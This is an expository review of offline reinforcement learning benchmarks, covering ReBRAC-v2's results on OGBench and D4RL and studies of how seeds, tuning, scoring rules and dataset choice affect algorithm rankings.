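The advantage over recorded returns is largest on the noisy data, as one would expect, since a recorded sequence there is a poor guide to what a good policy would do next. The average on the open tasks depends heavily on the cube tasks. The universal horizon model scores 56% with three cubes and 16% with four. In the giant humanoid maze, it scores 10%, compared with 46% for recorded returns, a difference the paper attributes to the difficulty of modeling such a complex body.

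These papers state motives other than solving OGBench's list of open tasks. Dong and colleagues wanted to stop fine-tuning from destroying a good flow policy, and *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (SQAM) aims to make such fine-tuning practical for large robot policies. In its final test, SQAM raised a real two-armed robot's success at flipping a plastic bag from 15 of 30 attempts to 25 of 30. Zemtsov and colleagues studied how to extract a policy from a value function. Chung and colleagues come closest to targeting the list, because they set out to improve long-horizon learning and chose the open tasks to test it.

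### ReBRAC-v2 and the 50 common tasks

In August 2026, Tarasov and Katzschmann asked whether such machinery is necessary. ReBRAC-v2 keeps ReBRAC's simple structure and updates nearly every component.

The policy is a normalizing flow, a chain of 14 reversible transformations that turns a random point into an action in a single pass. Because the transformations are reversible, the network can calculate the exact probability of any recorded action, and the critic's gradient can pass directly through it. Training pulls the policy towards the data by raising the probability of the recorded actions and reducing the distance between them and the policy's own samples.

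Four critics estimate values by classifying them into 201 intervals instead of predicting one number. The update target uses the average of their estimates, and the policy maximizes the lowest of the four. Training takes a million updates. The first 100,000 train the policy by imitation alone, the next 200,000 train only the critics, and the remaining 700,000 train both. When the policy runs, it generates 32 candidate actions, adjusts each twice in the direction of higher value, and takes the best.

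The settings came from an automated search of 576 combinations, with one training run per combination on each of six OGBench tasks, or 3,456 runs in total. Tarasov and Katzschmann then fixed everything except the two settings that control the strength of the pull towards the data. For each environment, they tried 16 pairs of values on the default task, with four runs per pair, and used the best pair for the other four tasks. The final scores come from new runs, but the selection used test runs in the simulator.

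The comparison covers the 50 single-task problems that recent papers usually report, five in each of ten environments. ReBRAC-v2 averages 74.8%, and the next-best method, DriftQL, averages 52.3%. ReBRAC-v2 ranks first in eight environments. On the large humanoid maze, it scores 72% and the next-best method scores 15%. On the 40 tasks not used for selection, ReBRAC-v2 still averages 74% against 54%, so selection doesn't explain its lead.

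The comparison doesn't include the adjoint-matching methods. SQAM also averages 75% on 50 tasks, but its set replaces the single-cube and ant soccer environments with three-cube and four-cube ones, and four of its environments use larger datasets. Its set and the comparison's set share six environments with official data of the same kind.

| Environment | ReBRAC-v2 | TRQAM | SQAM |
|---|---|---|---|
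| Large ant maze | 98% | 89% | 91% |
| Medium humanoid maze | 87% | 84% | 94% |
| Large humanoid maze | 72% | 36% | 54% |
| Scene | 95% | 79% | 79% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two cubes | 8% | 81% | 58% |
| Average | 77% | 78% | 79% |

On this evidence, the three perform about equally overall, and ReBRAC-v2 loses its advantage on a single environment. Tarasov and Katzschmann have no conclusive explanation for its failure on two cubes. They found that removing some of the critics' regularization raised the score on the default two-cube task from 15% to 25% but lowered the score on the giant ant maze from 88% to 59%.

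Other experiments show that the parts of the method depend on each other. On the six tasks used for the search, the full method averages 64%. Without the distance term, the policy learns only from the probability of recorded actions, and the average falls to 7%, or 19% after retuning. Replacing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into network updates, with a more common one cuts the average to 22%. The search had also found good combinations with that optimizer, so the drop comes from switching optimizers while keeping the other settings fixed.

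### The other 185 tasks

Tarasov and Katzschmann also ran ReBRAC-v2 on the rest of the original suite that uses exact positions, completing the first run over all 235 single-task problems (five for each of 47 datasets). ReBRAC-v2 averages 40.6% on the 185 problems outside the common set, even though the researchers widened the grid of strengths for some of them. Its average over all 235 is about 48%, compared with 75% on the common 50.

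The common set contains only one type of dataset for each environment, and for the mazes it is always the one with long walks. ReBRAC-v2 scores very differently on datasets of short walks, which a policy must stitch together.

| Robot | Maze | Long recorded walks | Short recorded walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Medium | 100% | 90% |
| Point | Large | 85% | 0% |
| Point | Giant | 99% | 0% |
| Ant | Medium | 98% | 95% |
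| Ant | Large | 98% | 26% |
| Ant | Giant | 75% | 2% |
| Humanoid | Medium | 87% | 91% |
| Humanoid | Large | 72% | 18% |
| Humanoid | Giant | 39% | 10% |

The point robot gives the clearest evidence because it has almost nothing to learn about movement. It crosses the giant maze 99% of the time after training on long walks but never after training on short ones, so the failure must come from joining short walks together. On the giant ant maze with short walks, the score is 2%, the same as the best algorithm's score when OGBench was released, although this task was not on the list of unsolved tasks.

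Trained on the same short walks in the large mazes, DAF scores 56% with the ant, about twice ReBRAC-v2's score, and 48% with the humanoid, nearly three times its score. DAF also uses one policy for all five goals. Methods that learn distances between arbitrary states apparently have an advantage at stitching that cannot be seen in the single-task comparisons on the common 50 tasks.

The larger cube tasks are the other main gap. ReBRAC-v2 scores below 2% on three cubes and zero on four, with both types of recording. Noise alone doesn't make a task hard, since ReBRAC-v2 scores 100% on the noisier recordings for one cube and for the 3×3 puzzle.

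## 2021 to 2026: whether higher scores mean better algorithms

ReBRAC-v2 averages 75% on the 50 OGBench tasks that most papers report and about 48% on the full suite, so the choice of tasks alone changes its score by about 27 percentage points. Scores also depend on random variation between training runs, tuning effort, small coding decisions and the rule for scoring a policy. Since 2021, several groups have measured these effects and found that some are as large as the gaps between competing algorithms.

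### Luck in a handful of training runs

Training an algorithm twice on the same data produces two different policies, because the networks start from random numbers and train on the data in a random order. Researchers therefore report an average over several training runs, usually three to ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested whether that many runs are enough.

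"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) examined five published algorithms on Atari 100k, an online benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. The study trained each algorithm 100 times, then drew small groups of runs at random to see what a team with only a few runs would have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that a reliable comparison took 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm, DER, may well be better than another, OTR, although the published medians put OTR ahead. Small samples also biased the median. For the algorithm SPR, five runs gave a median 0.03 higher on average than 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a rival.

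The scoring rule mattered even more in some cases. The published score for an algorithm called CURL was a kind of maximum over several evaluations instead of the final performance. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above that score, though the literature had ranked CURL higher.

These experiments concern online learning, but offline scores can be just as noisy. HIQL scored 60% on the 4×4 button puzzle from camera images, with a standard deviation of 41 points over four runs. The average is therefore uncertain by about 20 points, and four new runs could easily have averaged 40% or 80%.

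### The interquartile mean

As part of the remedy, Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing results with the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose two methods each have two runs on each of four tasks. Each method then has eight normalized scores, and its IQM is the average of the middle four.

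| Method | Scores in ascending order | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90, 250 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| B | 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75 | 65 | 65 |

For method A, the IQM is the average of 40, 50, 60 and 80. Method A has the higher mean only because one run scored 250. If that run had scored 100, A's mean would have dropped to 53.8 and its IQM would have stayed the same. The median has the opposite weakness, since a method can score zero on almost half of the tasks without lowering its median.

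They also recommend a confidence interval. To compute one, a researcher draws a new set of runs for each task from the existing ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the IQM, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Ten runs per task give good intervals, while three give intervals that are too narrow.

The IQM suits benchmarks with many tasks of moderate difficulty, but it can hide progress on a group of tasks that a policy either solves or fails completely. In the 4×5 button puzzle, with five goals and four runs, a method that always solves one goal and never the others has four scores of 100 and sixteen of 0. Its mean is 20, but its IQM is 0 because all the successes fall in the discarded top quarter. The IQM also gives 100 to a method that always solves four of the five goals and never the fifth. For unsolved tasks, a table of scores for each goal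 is more informative than the mean or the IQM.

### Simple methods with careful engineering

A higher score may also come from details that have little to do with the algorithm's main idea. Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Shane Gu tested this by building the simplest competitor they could. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they took TD3, a standard online algorithm, and made one change to its policy update. The result, TD3+BC, minimizes

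$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big]$$

The policy π maps a state s to an action, and a is the action in the recordings. The first term rewards actions with high estimated value, and the second penalizes distance from the recorded action. λ is a chosen weight divided by the average size of the value estimates, which keeps the two terms on a similar scale. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this loss to teach the basic trade-off of the field.

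In the plus-shaped maze, suppose again that the robot can move freely in two dimensions and that half of the recorded moves at junction B go north and half go south. The average penalty is 1 for standing still and 2 for going fully north. North is worth 0.81 and standing still 0.73. Dividing the difference by the dataset's average value of about 0.74 gives north an advantage of only about 0.11. If value rises evenly between standing still and going fully north, the policy's best compromise is to push north at about a fifth of full strength, even with a weight of 4 on value. TD3+BC therefore handles mixed recordings badly, a weakness that flow policies address.

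This weakness matters less on D4RL's running tasks, where a single policy often produced the data. TD3+BC matched the best existing methods on those tasks, and Fujimoto and Gu concluded that researchers had neglected simple approaches in favor of elaborate ones.

ReBRAC, from 2023, kept the same principle and changed the engineering. The settings below come from Jackson and colleagues, who rebuilt both algorithms.

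| Setting | TD3+BC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions per training step | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers in the policy and value networks | 2 | 3 |
| Layer normalization, which keeps signals inside the network on a steady scale | No | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Penalty for unrecorded actions inside the value targets | None | Weight up to 0.1 |
| Range of the main trade-off between value and imitation | Fourfold | 2,000-fold |

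ReBRAC leads IQL by more than 20 points on AntMaze, although none of the rows describes a new theory of offline learning. Some of that lead may come from tuning rather than from deeper networks and larger batches. As the last row shows, ReBRAC's developers could choose from a much wider range of settings, and Jackson and colleagues note that the chosen settings differ between datasets.

Other studies found similar effects in well-known algorithms. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* varied 20 low-level choices in CQL, IQL and a third method. According to Omi and colleagues, the results showed that many reported gains came from those choices instead of the central algorithm, and that the effect of each choice depended on the data.

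Comparisons are more reliable when one group implements every method. CORL, a library that Denis Tarasov and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023, puts each algorithm in a single file so that readers can see every detail. Tarasov's group ran ten algorithms on 30 D4RL datasets of consistent versions. This avoided errors from copying baseline scores out of papers that used other versions, but differences in tuning remained. Plain imitation often ranks near the bottom in CORL, but Omi and colleagues found it near the middle after extensive tuning.

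Jackson and colleagues wrote their implementations so that a new algorithm differs from the one it builds on by only a few lines of code. Their implementations also train faster. A CQL run takes about ten minutes, compared with 180 in CORL, which makes fair tuning practical for smaller laboratories.

### Tuning in the simulator

Most papers choose settings by running candidate policies in the test simulator, which conflicts with the premise of offline learning. In the small maze, for example, a researcher might have to choose between a weak and a strong penalty for unrecorded actions. With the weak penalty, the policy follows the false estimate of 0.95 for going east and walks into the dead end. With the strong one, it goes north. No recorded walk enters the east corridor, so the dataset contains no evidence about which setting is right. A single test run would show which one is, but offline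 learning is supposed to work without such runs.

OGBench tests each trained policy with 750 attempts, so comparing two settings takes 1,500, more than the 1,000 recorded trajectories in its large ant maze dataset. Although these attempts produce only scores and no new training data, a hospital or a power company still could not run them.

The usual defense of tuning in the simulator is that it isolates the algorithm. A score depends both on how an algorithm learns and on how someone chose its settings, and nobody has a reliable way to choose settings from recorded data. When Qin and colleagues tried one method of doing so on NeoRL, it did worse than picking a policy at random. If benchmarks required selection from recorded data alone, selection errors could therefore hide real differences between algorithms. Tarasov and Katzschmann describe their selection for ReBRAC-v2 as "environment-assisted",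 but say that every update to the policy uses only recorded data.

This is a reasonable defense for research on learning algorithms, provided that every method gets the same amount of tuning. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) showed what happens when tuning is unequal. They used the published NeoRL results for Hopper to calculate the best return a user could expect after testing a given number of randomly chosen policies.

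| Method | Settings tried | 1 tested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | | | |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | |

In the imitation row, for example, the figures imply that the three policies scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. Picking one at random gives 1,794 on average. Two of the three pairs contain the best policy, and the best score in the other pair is 1,813, so testing two policies and keeping the better one gives 2,057 on average.

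Papers normally report only each method's best result, which here would make CQL look much better than imitation (2,832 against 2,179) even though CQL had thirty tries and imitation had three. A user who can test at most four policies does at least as well with imitation as with CQL. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then tuned all methods equally on tasks from finance, energy management and industrial control, and imitation remained competitive when only a few policies could be tested.

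The right budget depends on the application. A website operator can try dozens of policies on small groups of visitors, while a hospital may be able to try only one. A curve over all budgets is useful to both, and it requires no training beyond the original search.

### Clean Slate's protocol

Jackson and colleagues turned this idea into a stricter procedure in 2025. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had counted tested policies as if each test revealed a policy's true quality. A real test is one noisy episode, so Jackson and colleagues count episodes. For each algorithm and dataset, their procedure is:

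1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from a range that stays fixed across datasets, and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the scores.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time.
4. After each episode, record the true average score of the policy that the user currently believes is best.
5. Repeat the simulation 500 times and average the results.

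The simulated user follows a standard strategy called an upper-confidence-bound bandit. It tries each policy once, then at each step tests the one with the highest average score plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as a policy accumulates episodes, so the user gradually stops testing the poor ones.

In some cases, more testing temporarily led to a worse choice because of what Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, which have a lower average score than the good policies but a higher best episode. Suppose a steady policy always scores 90, and an erratic one scores 100 half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. After one episode of each, the erratic policy looks better half the time. With seven such erratic policies, at least one will score 100 in 99% of cases. ReBRAC produced distractor policies on D4RL's medium Hopper data, so a laboratory that picks a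 winner from a few episodes can easily pick the wrong one.

Across nine D4RL datasets, no algorithm did consistently well. ReBRAC was the best for at least some testing budgets on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the running tasks, three methods that learn a simulator from the data never ranked above sixth of ten and never beat plain imitation. Their developers had originally tested them only on running tasks. When the ten algorithms first appeared, only CQL, IQL and ReBRAC had results on both the kitchen tasks and the full set of AntMaze tasks, and none of the ten had results on D4RL's traffic or driving tasks.

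### Changing one part at a time

The clearest evidence for a new idea comes from a comparison that changes only that idea and tunes both versions equally. Park and colleagues did this when they added n-step returns to SAC+BC, so the large gain on the 4×5 puzzle almost certainly came from the algorithm. In a smaller example, Jackson and colleagues replaced ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's weighted version by changing only configuration options in shared code. The combination beat ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of nine datasets and lost to it at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven.

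Changing one part of an algorithm without retuning the rest can exaggerate that part's importance. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the squared-distance penalty from ReBRAC-v2, the average score fell by 14.6 points. After they retuned the remaining penalties, the drop was only 4 points.

### 160,000 training runs

Omi and colleagues published the largest test of these effects in September 2026. They used almost a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from continuous control tasks such as running, mazes and robot hands. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried up to 200 combinations of settings and scored the final policy from each over 100 episodes. They averaged the best quarter of the scores to avoid rewarding a single lucky combination.

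One pair can use 20,000 test episodes, which is nearly unlimited tuning in the simulator by Jackson and colleagues' standard. The study therefore measures what algorithms can achieve with extensive tuning and how much they lose without it.

Across 25 environments, the same six algorithms had an interquartile mean (IQM) score of 0.47 with the default settings of a widely used library and 0.93 after full tuning, where 1 is the average return of the recorded data. Omi and colleagues also built better defaults without testing on the target environment. They took the best tenth of the runs on other environments and used the median value of each setting, which raised the IQM to 0.70. About half of the gain from tuning is therefore available without such testing, if simulators for similar tasks exist.

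Tuning also changed rankings. BCQ ranked above IQL when Omi and colleagues ran the original code with its recommended settings on 49 datasets, but IQL overtook it after tuning. In continuous control, 25 to 50 tuning trials per algorithm captured most of the improvement in scores, but the ranking kept shifting after that, so stopping when scores level off may still give the wrong order.

Scores also varied more between settings than between repeated runs of one setting in 92% of the 731 pairs that Omi and colleagues examined. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Following the advice to run more seeds therefore measures random variation accurately, but it cannot make up for only three attempts to find good settings for a method.

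### Which datasets a benchmark includes

Omi and colleagues then asked how much the choice of datasets affects which algorithm wins. For each of four subset sizes, they drew 2,000 random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both the IQM and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from the expert's level.

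| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets with a different winner | 24.7% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 15.5% |

At 25 datasets, the rate was still about 10%. Published comparisons are often this small. The main continuous-control comparison for Decision Transformer used 12 datasets, and Jackson and colleagues used nine. The 50 commonly used OGBench tasks come from only ten datasets, with five goals in each.

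Omi and colleagues also searched the random subsets for ones on which particular methods did best. ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, clearly wins on one set of 12 datasets, Decision Transformer wins on another set of ten, and BCQ wins on a third set of 12. A researcher who tried several combinations of datasets and published the most favorable one could present any of the three as the best method, using a benchmark of reasonable size.

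The percentages in the table need careful interpretation because the strongest algorithms often have similar scores. When two algorithms are nearly tied, a few datasets can reverse their order with no practical consequence. The deliberately chosen subsets are more worrying because the winning algorithms lead by a clear margin on them.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of datasets. ACT ranks first in continuous control, and a version of imitation that discards poor trajectories ranks first on Atari. But 28 of the 57 continuous-control datasets come from a collection in which each dataset records a single trained agent. Copying that agent scores about 100, which leaves value learning little to improve on, and seven of the ten algorithms have IQMs between 101.7 and 103.5 on these datasets. On AntMaze, where stitching helps, plain imitation has an IQM of 22 and IQL has an IQM of 57.

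Omi and colleagues also grouped the datasets by who produced them: people, scripts, trained agents, imitators, or planners combined with trained agents. Algorithm rankings on data from one source were poor predictors of rankings on data from another. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten algorithms, an average of about 26 were in the same order for any two sources, compared with 22 or 23 expected by chance. For random groups of the same sizes, the average was about 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is small, and four of the five groups have only four to eight datasets, so the evidence that the source itself matters is at most suggestive.

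Their model for predicting which algorithms suit a new dataset supports the same conclusion, however. The source of the recordings and episode length carried the most information, while dataset size carried little. That result is based on 57 datasets, which don't include the same task at several sizes.

### A regenerated D4RL

Comparing new scores with old ones has also become harder because D4RL's datasets depend on versions of Gym and MuJoCo that nobody maintains. D4RL's designers also didn't store the generation settings with the data. Younis and colleagues therefore regenerated the tasks on current software for Minari, which they described in November 2026. They followed the original procedures, but the simulators had changed, so the new recordings differ from the old ones.

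The new ball mazes give the policy a goal and use different reference scores, so their results can't be compared directly with the published Maze2D tables. Minari has new recordings for the running tasks and scores policies against its own stronger experts, so those scores aren't on D4RL's scale either. The robot-hand tasks changed less. Their expert data remain easy to imitate, and the human and cloned data for the door, hammer and ball tasks remain hard to learn from.

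AntMaze changed the most. On the original data, Tarasov and Katzschmann report averages of 17.2 for plain imitation and 57.2 for IQL, a value-learning method. On the regenerated data, Younis and colleagues measured 47.0 and 48.6, which reduces IQL's lead from 40 points to 1.6. They attribute the higher imitation scores to a different maze implementation and new planner routes.

The scoring rule may explain as much. Younis and colleagues trained CORL's implementations three times with settings tuned for the old data, and reported the best checkpoint of each run because some algorithms collapse late in training. They warn that such scores are optimistic. Omi and colleagues also trained on Minari's AntMaze data, though on an earlier version, and scored only the final policy. IQL leads again in their results.

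| Maze, varied starts and goals | Imitation, best checkpoint | Imitation, final policy | IQL, best checkpoint | IQL, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 16.3 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 36.7 |
| Large | 16.0 | 0.4 | 24.3 | 32.2 |

The two studies also differ in tuning and score normalization, so the table can't show which difference matters most. Still, two careful groups using nominally the same regenerated benchmark in the same year disagreed about whether IQL is far better than imitation or barely better. CQL is an even more extreme case, scoring 46.3 on the smallest maze in one study and 1.0 in the other.

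A researcher who tests a new method on Minari can't reuse baseline scores from D4RL papers, or from Minari papers that used a different scoring rule. They have to rerun the baselines under the same conditions. Minari records those conditions, which makes this easier, and Omi and colleagues have released all their trained policies, so others can rescore them under a different rule.

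## How benchmarks steer what researchers work on

A researcher with a new method has to compare it with older ones, and rerunning them all takes a lot of time and computation. It is usually easiest to use a benchmark on which other groups have already published scores. When a whole field does this, its choice of benchmarks also determines which problems get attention. Several studies have measured this effect across machine learning, mostly for images and text.

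### Concentration on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use is within research areas, with data from Papers With Code, a public catalog that links papers to the datasets they use. Their first analysis covers 26,691 papers in 133 areas, such as image generation. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

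Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within research areas, and found that the median area had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 by 2020. With their correction for small samples, an area has that coefficient if 70 papers use one dataset and ten papers use each of three others. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

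Researchers had other datasets to choose from. In the median area, 62.5% of the distinct datasets were built for that area, but 57.8% of usage went to datasets built for something else. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all usage.

Offline RL researchers also borrow benchmarks built mainly for other purposes. Cheng and colleagues, Chung and colleagues and *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* all use the single-task versions of OGBench, which was designed mainly for goal-conditioned RL. Benchmark creation is also concentrated, with Sergey Levine co-authoring both D4RL and OGBench. He also co-authored CQL and IQL, two of the methods that made the most progress on D4RL's mazes.

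### Saturated and abandoned benchmarks

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 image and language benchmarks from the same catalog. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they classified 1,079 curves of the best score over time. About 43% rose steadily, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump. The catalog captured only about a third of record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned may not be.

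In their account, a curve can be flat because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. Loss of interest is easy to overlook in offline RL. None of the recent papers that were compared earlier attempted OGBench's hardest drawing task on the published data, so the lack of progress on it is not evidence that the task is hard.

Ott and colleagues also compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few papers used.

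| Trait | Heavily used | Little used |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 |
| Median number of sub-benchmarks | 2 | 1 |
| Has its own public leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author from a leading institution | 50% | 20% |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

With 20 datasets in each group, these are only associations. D4RL and OGBench have the first two traits, since they contain many types of task and came from well-known laboratories. NeoRL also covers several domains and arguably has more realistic data, but it has been used far less, so variety alone doesn't explain adoption.

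### How long D4RL has been the default

Citation counts are a poor measure of how much researchers use a benchmark, and the experiments reported in papers are a better one. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets, and only a small fraction reported results on the dataset they cited.

Younis and colleagues still called D4RL the default offline benchmark in November 2026, more than six years after its release. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls it the standard suite and reports that a large fraction of the papers it covers include D4RL results. According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, D4RL's standard tasks became saturated in 2024. Researchers therefore kept using D4RL for at least two years after many of its tasks had stopped distinguishing good methods from one another.

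Researchers keep using D4RL partly because many published scores are available for comparison. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) tests its method on 144 tasks, with about 15,000 training runs in total, and includes D4RL tasks so that its results can be compared with existing work. It also reports scores on Minari's regenerated data to help other groups move away from D4RL.

OGBench spread quickly among researchers who work on flow policies and value learning. Flow Q-Learning (FQL) used it as the main benchmark in 2025 and also reported D4RL scores. By May 2026, Chung and colleagues were running all their experiments on it. These papers come from a narrow part of the field, so they don't show what share of offline RL research has moved to OGBench.

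A second default set of tasks then formed within OGBench. The FQL paper reported results on 50 single-task problems, *Guided Flow Policy* compared ten earlier methods on the same 50, and Chung and colleagues describe this set as common in earlier studies. The set omits the mazes with short recorded walks, on which ReBRAC-v2 does badly. A default also formed within D4RL. According to Jackson and colleagues, its running tasks are the most widely studied domain, though papers often omit the random and expert datasets for those tasks. The Atari experiments in the method papers they checked covered only five games.

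### Why rankings can hold when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agrees with most complaints about benchmarks but argues that they have worked anyway. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that they are valuable for ranking models. A model's accuracy on one dataset rarely carries over to another, but the ranking of models often does.

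Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this on ImageNet, the image collection at the center of deep learning in the 2010s. They built a new dataset of the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but made it as different from ImageNet as they could. They avoided ImageNet's categories and chose web pictures by how closely their captions matched the category, with no human labeling. Then they trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each.

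The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies were lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%. The relative improvement of each design over its predecessors was also about the same. Noisy labels and odd categories apparently made the test harder for every design without favoring any of them.

Offline RL seems to meet one condition for this stability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) summarizes evidence that rankings hold only when all models train on the same data, and an offline benchmark guarantees that they do. Even so, offline RL rankings are much less stable. All 36 pairs of network designs kept their order on the new images, while in the largest offline RL comparison only about 26 of 45 pairs of algorithms kept theirs when the source of recordings changed.

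AntMaze is a sharper example. CQL averaged about 30 points more than imitation on the original data but 15 points less on the regenerated data, even though the new data follows the original procedure far more closely than the new image collection follows ImageNet. Different scoring rules may explain part of this reversal.

Offline RL is probably different for several reasons. The nine network designs span about a decade of large improvements, while many offline algorithms perform similarly. Changing the images also leaves the task the same, but changing the recorded data can change what an offline algorithm has to do, from copying a good policy to combining parts of poor ones.

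Averaging over varied tasks can also make rankings unstable. Zhang and Hardt (2024) found that the more the tasks in a benchmark disagree about which model is best, the more easily trivial changes alter its overall ranking. Suppose method A beats method B on two tasks and loses on a third, and a paper ranks methods by their average position. A ranks first, with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak methods that come last on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third. A's average position becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67, so B ranks first although neither method has changed. Average success rates, which most OGBench papers report, don't change when other methods are added, but they still depend on the mix of tasks.

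*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the mix of tasks in a benchmark affects the ranking of algorithms. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has eight tasks, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Across those 70 choices, six of the more than 55 models came first at least once. The paper also compared seven algorithms on RL Unplugged. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of 0.49 with the overall ranking for the Atari games and 0.54 for the control tasks. This means that, on average, about 16 of the 21 pairs of algorithms were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 10 or 11 expected by chance.

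### The case for hard shared tasks

Koch and colleagues give reasons to expect, and even want, some concentration. A rich institution can pay for a dataset once and let everyone use it, which lowers the cost of entry. An agreed measure lets researchers judge a result quickly, without arguing over what counts as progress. A benchmark also needs many users before anyone can tell whether it measures something useful.

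*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* reports that papers on online RL with flow policies have not settled on common benchmarks, and it calls standardization a near-term priority.

Hard tasks direct researchers to problems that easy ones don't reveal. Scores of zero on D4RL's larger ant mazes exposed a weakness that CQL soon reduced. OGBench's hardest tasks prompted the experiment with up to a billion transitions, which researchers would have had little reason to run on tasks that existing methods already solved.

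### The case against

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a popular benchmark also favors established methods. Reviewers ask for results on the usual tasks, whether or not they suit a new idea. A new method then competes with years of accumulated tricks, because each paper copies settings and code from the last. On the 50 common OGBench tasks, a new method now has to beat ReBRAC-v2, whose settings came from a long automated search, so the first, rough version of a promising idea will usually lose.

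Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, question whether researchers have enough compute for careful comparisons. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic online environments, with about 334,000 runs of each algorithm in each environment, and treated the results as the true scores. They then drew small samples from these runs to imitate a normal study. With 100 runs per pair, the 95% interval for an algorithm's overall score was still about 0.15 wide, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. With fewer runs, the intervals missed the true score too often when the environments were weighted equally. They recommend at least 100 runs, while highly cited papers often use one, three or five.

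At that standard of 100 runs per task, the 50 common OGBench tasks would take 5,000 runs per method. At two to five hours per run, that is one to three years on one graphics card, not counting tuning. Jordan and colleagues studied algorithms that often perform similarly, though. A large gap, such as double SHARSA's lead over SAC+BC on the 4×5 puzzle with ten million transitions, takes far fewer runs to detect.

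They also object that a benchmark score shows that an algorithm worked but not why. In their survey of NeurIPS 2022 papers, 91% of the empirical reinforcement learning papers compared performance, and about 35% included controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. The combination lock is one such experiment, and it took little computing.

*Can we hop in general?* (2024), a discussion paper about the one-legged Hopper robot, asks what benchmark environments are supposed to represent. The most serious omission from offline RL benchmarks is choosing a policy without test runs, as a hospital or factory has to. Progress on this problem would be more useful to them than another five points on AntMaze. But D4RL and OGBench come with a simulator that researchers can use for tuning, and few have followed RL Unplugged and NeoRL in trying to do without one, so the benchmarks have narrowed what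 researchers study, or at least made this problem easy to avoid.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

Park and colleagues defend simulated tasks by pointing out that DQN, PPO and CQL all began in simulators. PPO, an online algorithm, is a good precedent because it later became a common way to train language models from human preferences. Its success shows that an idea tested on simulated robots can be useful in a very different field, but not that the ideas with the highest benchmark scores are the ones that will transfer.

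Some evidence suggests that progress on offline benchmarks carries over to other settings. SQAM, a method developed on OGBench, also made a real two-armed robot better at flipping a plastic bag, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. But a test of one task on one robot cannot establish whether OGBench's ranking of methods would hold on real hardware. A study of factory scheduling and another of very large populations of agents also adopted Schweighofer and colleagues' measures of dataset quality and coverage, though both used simulations.

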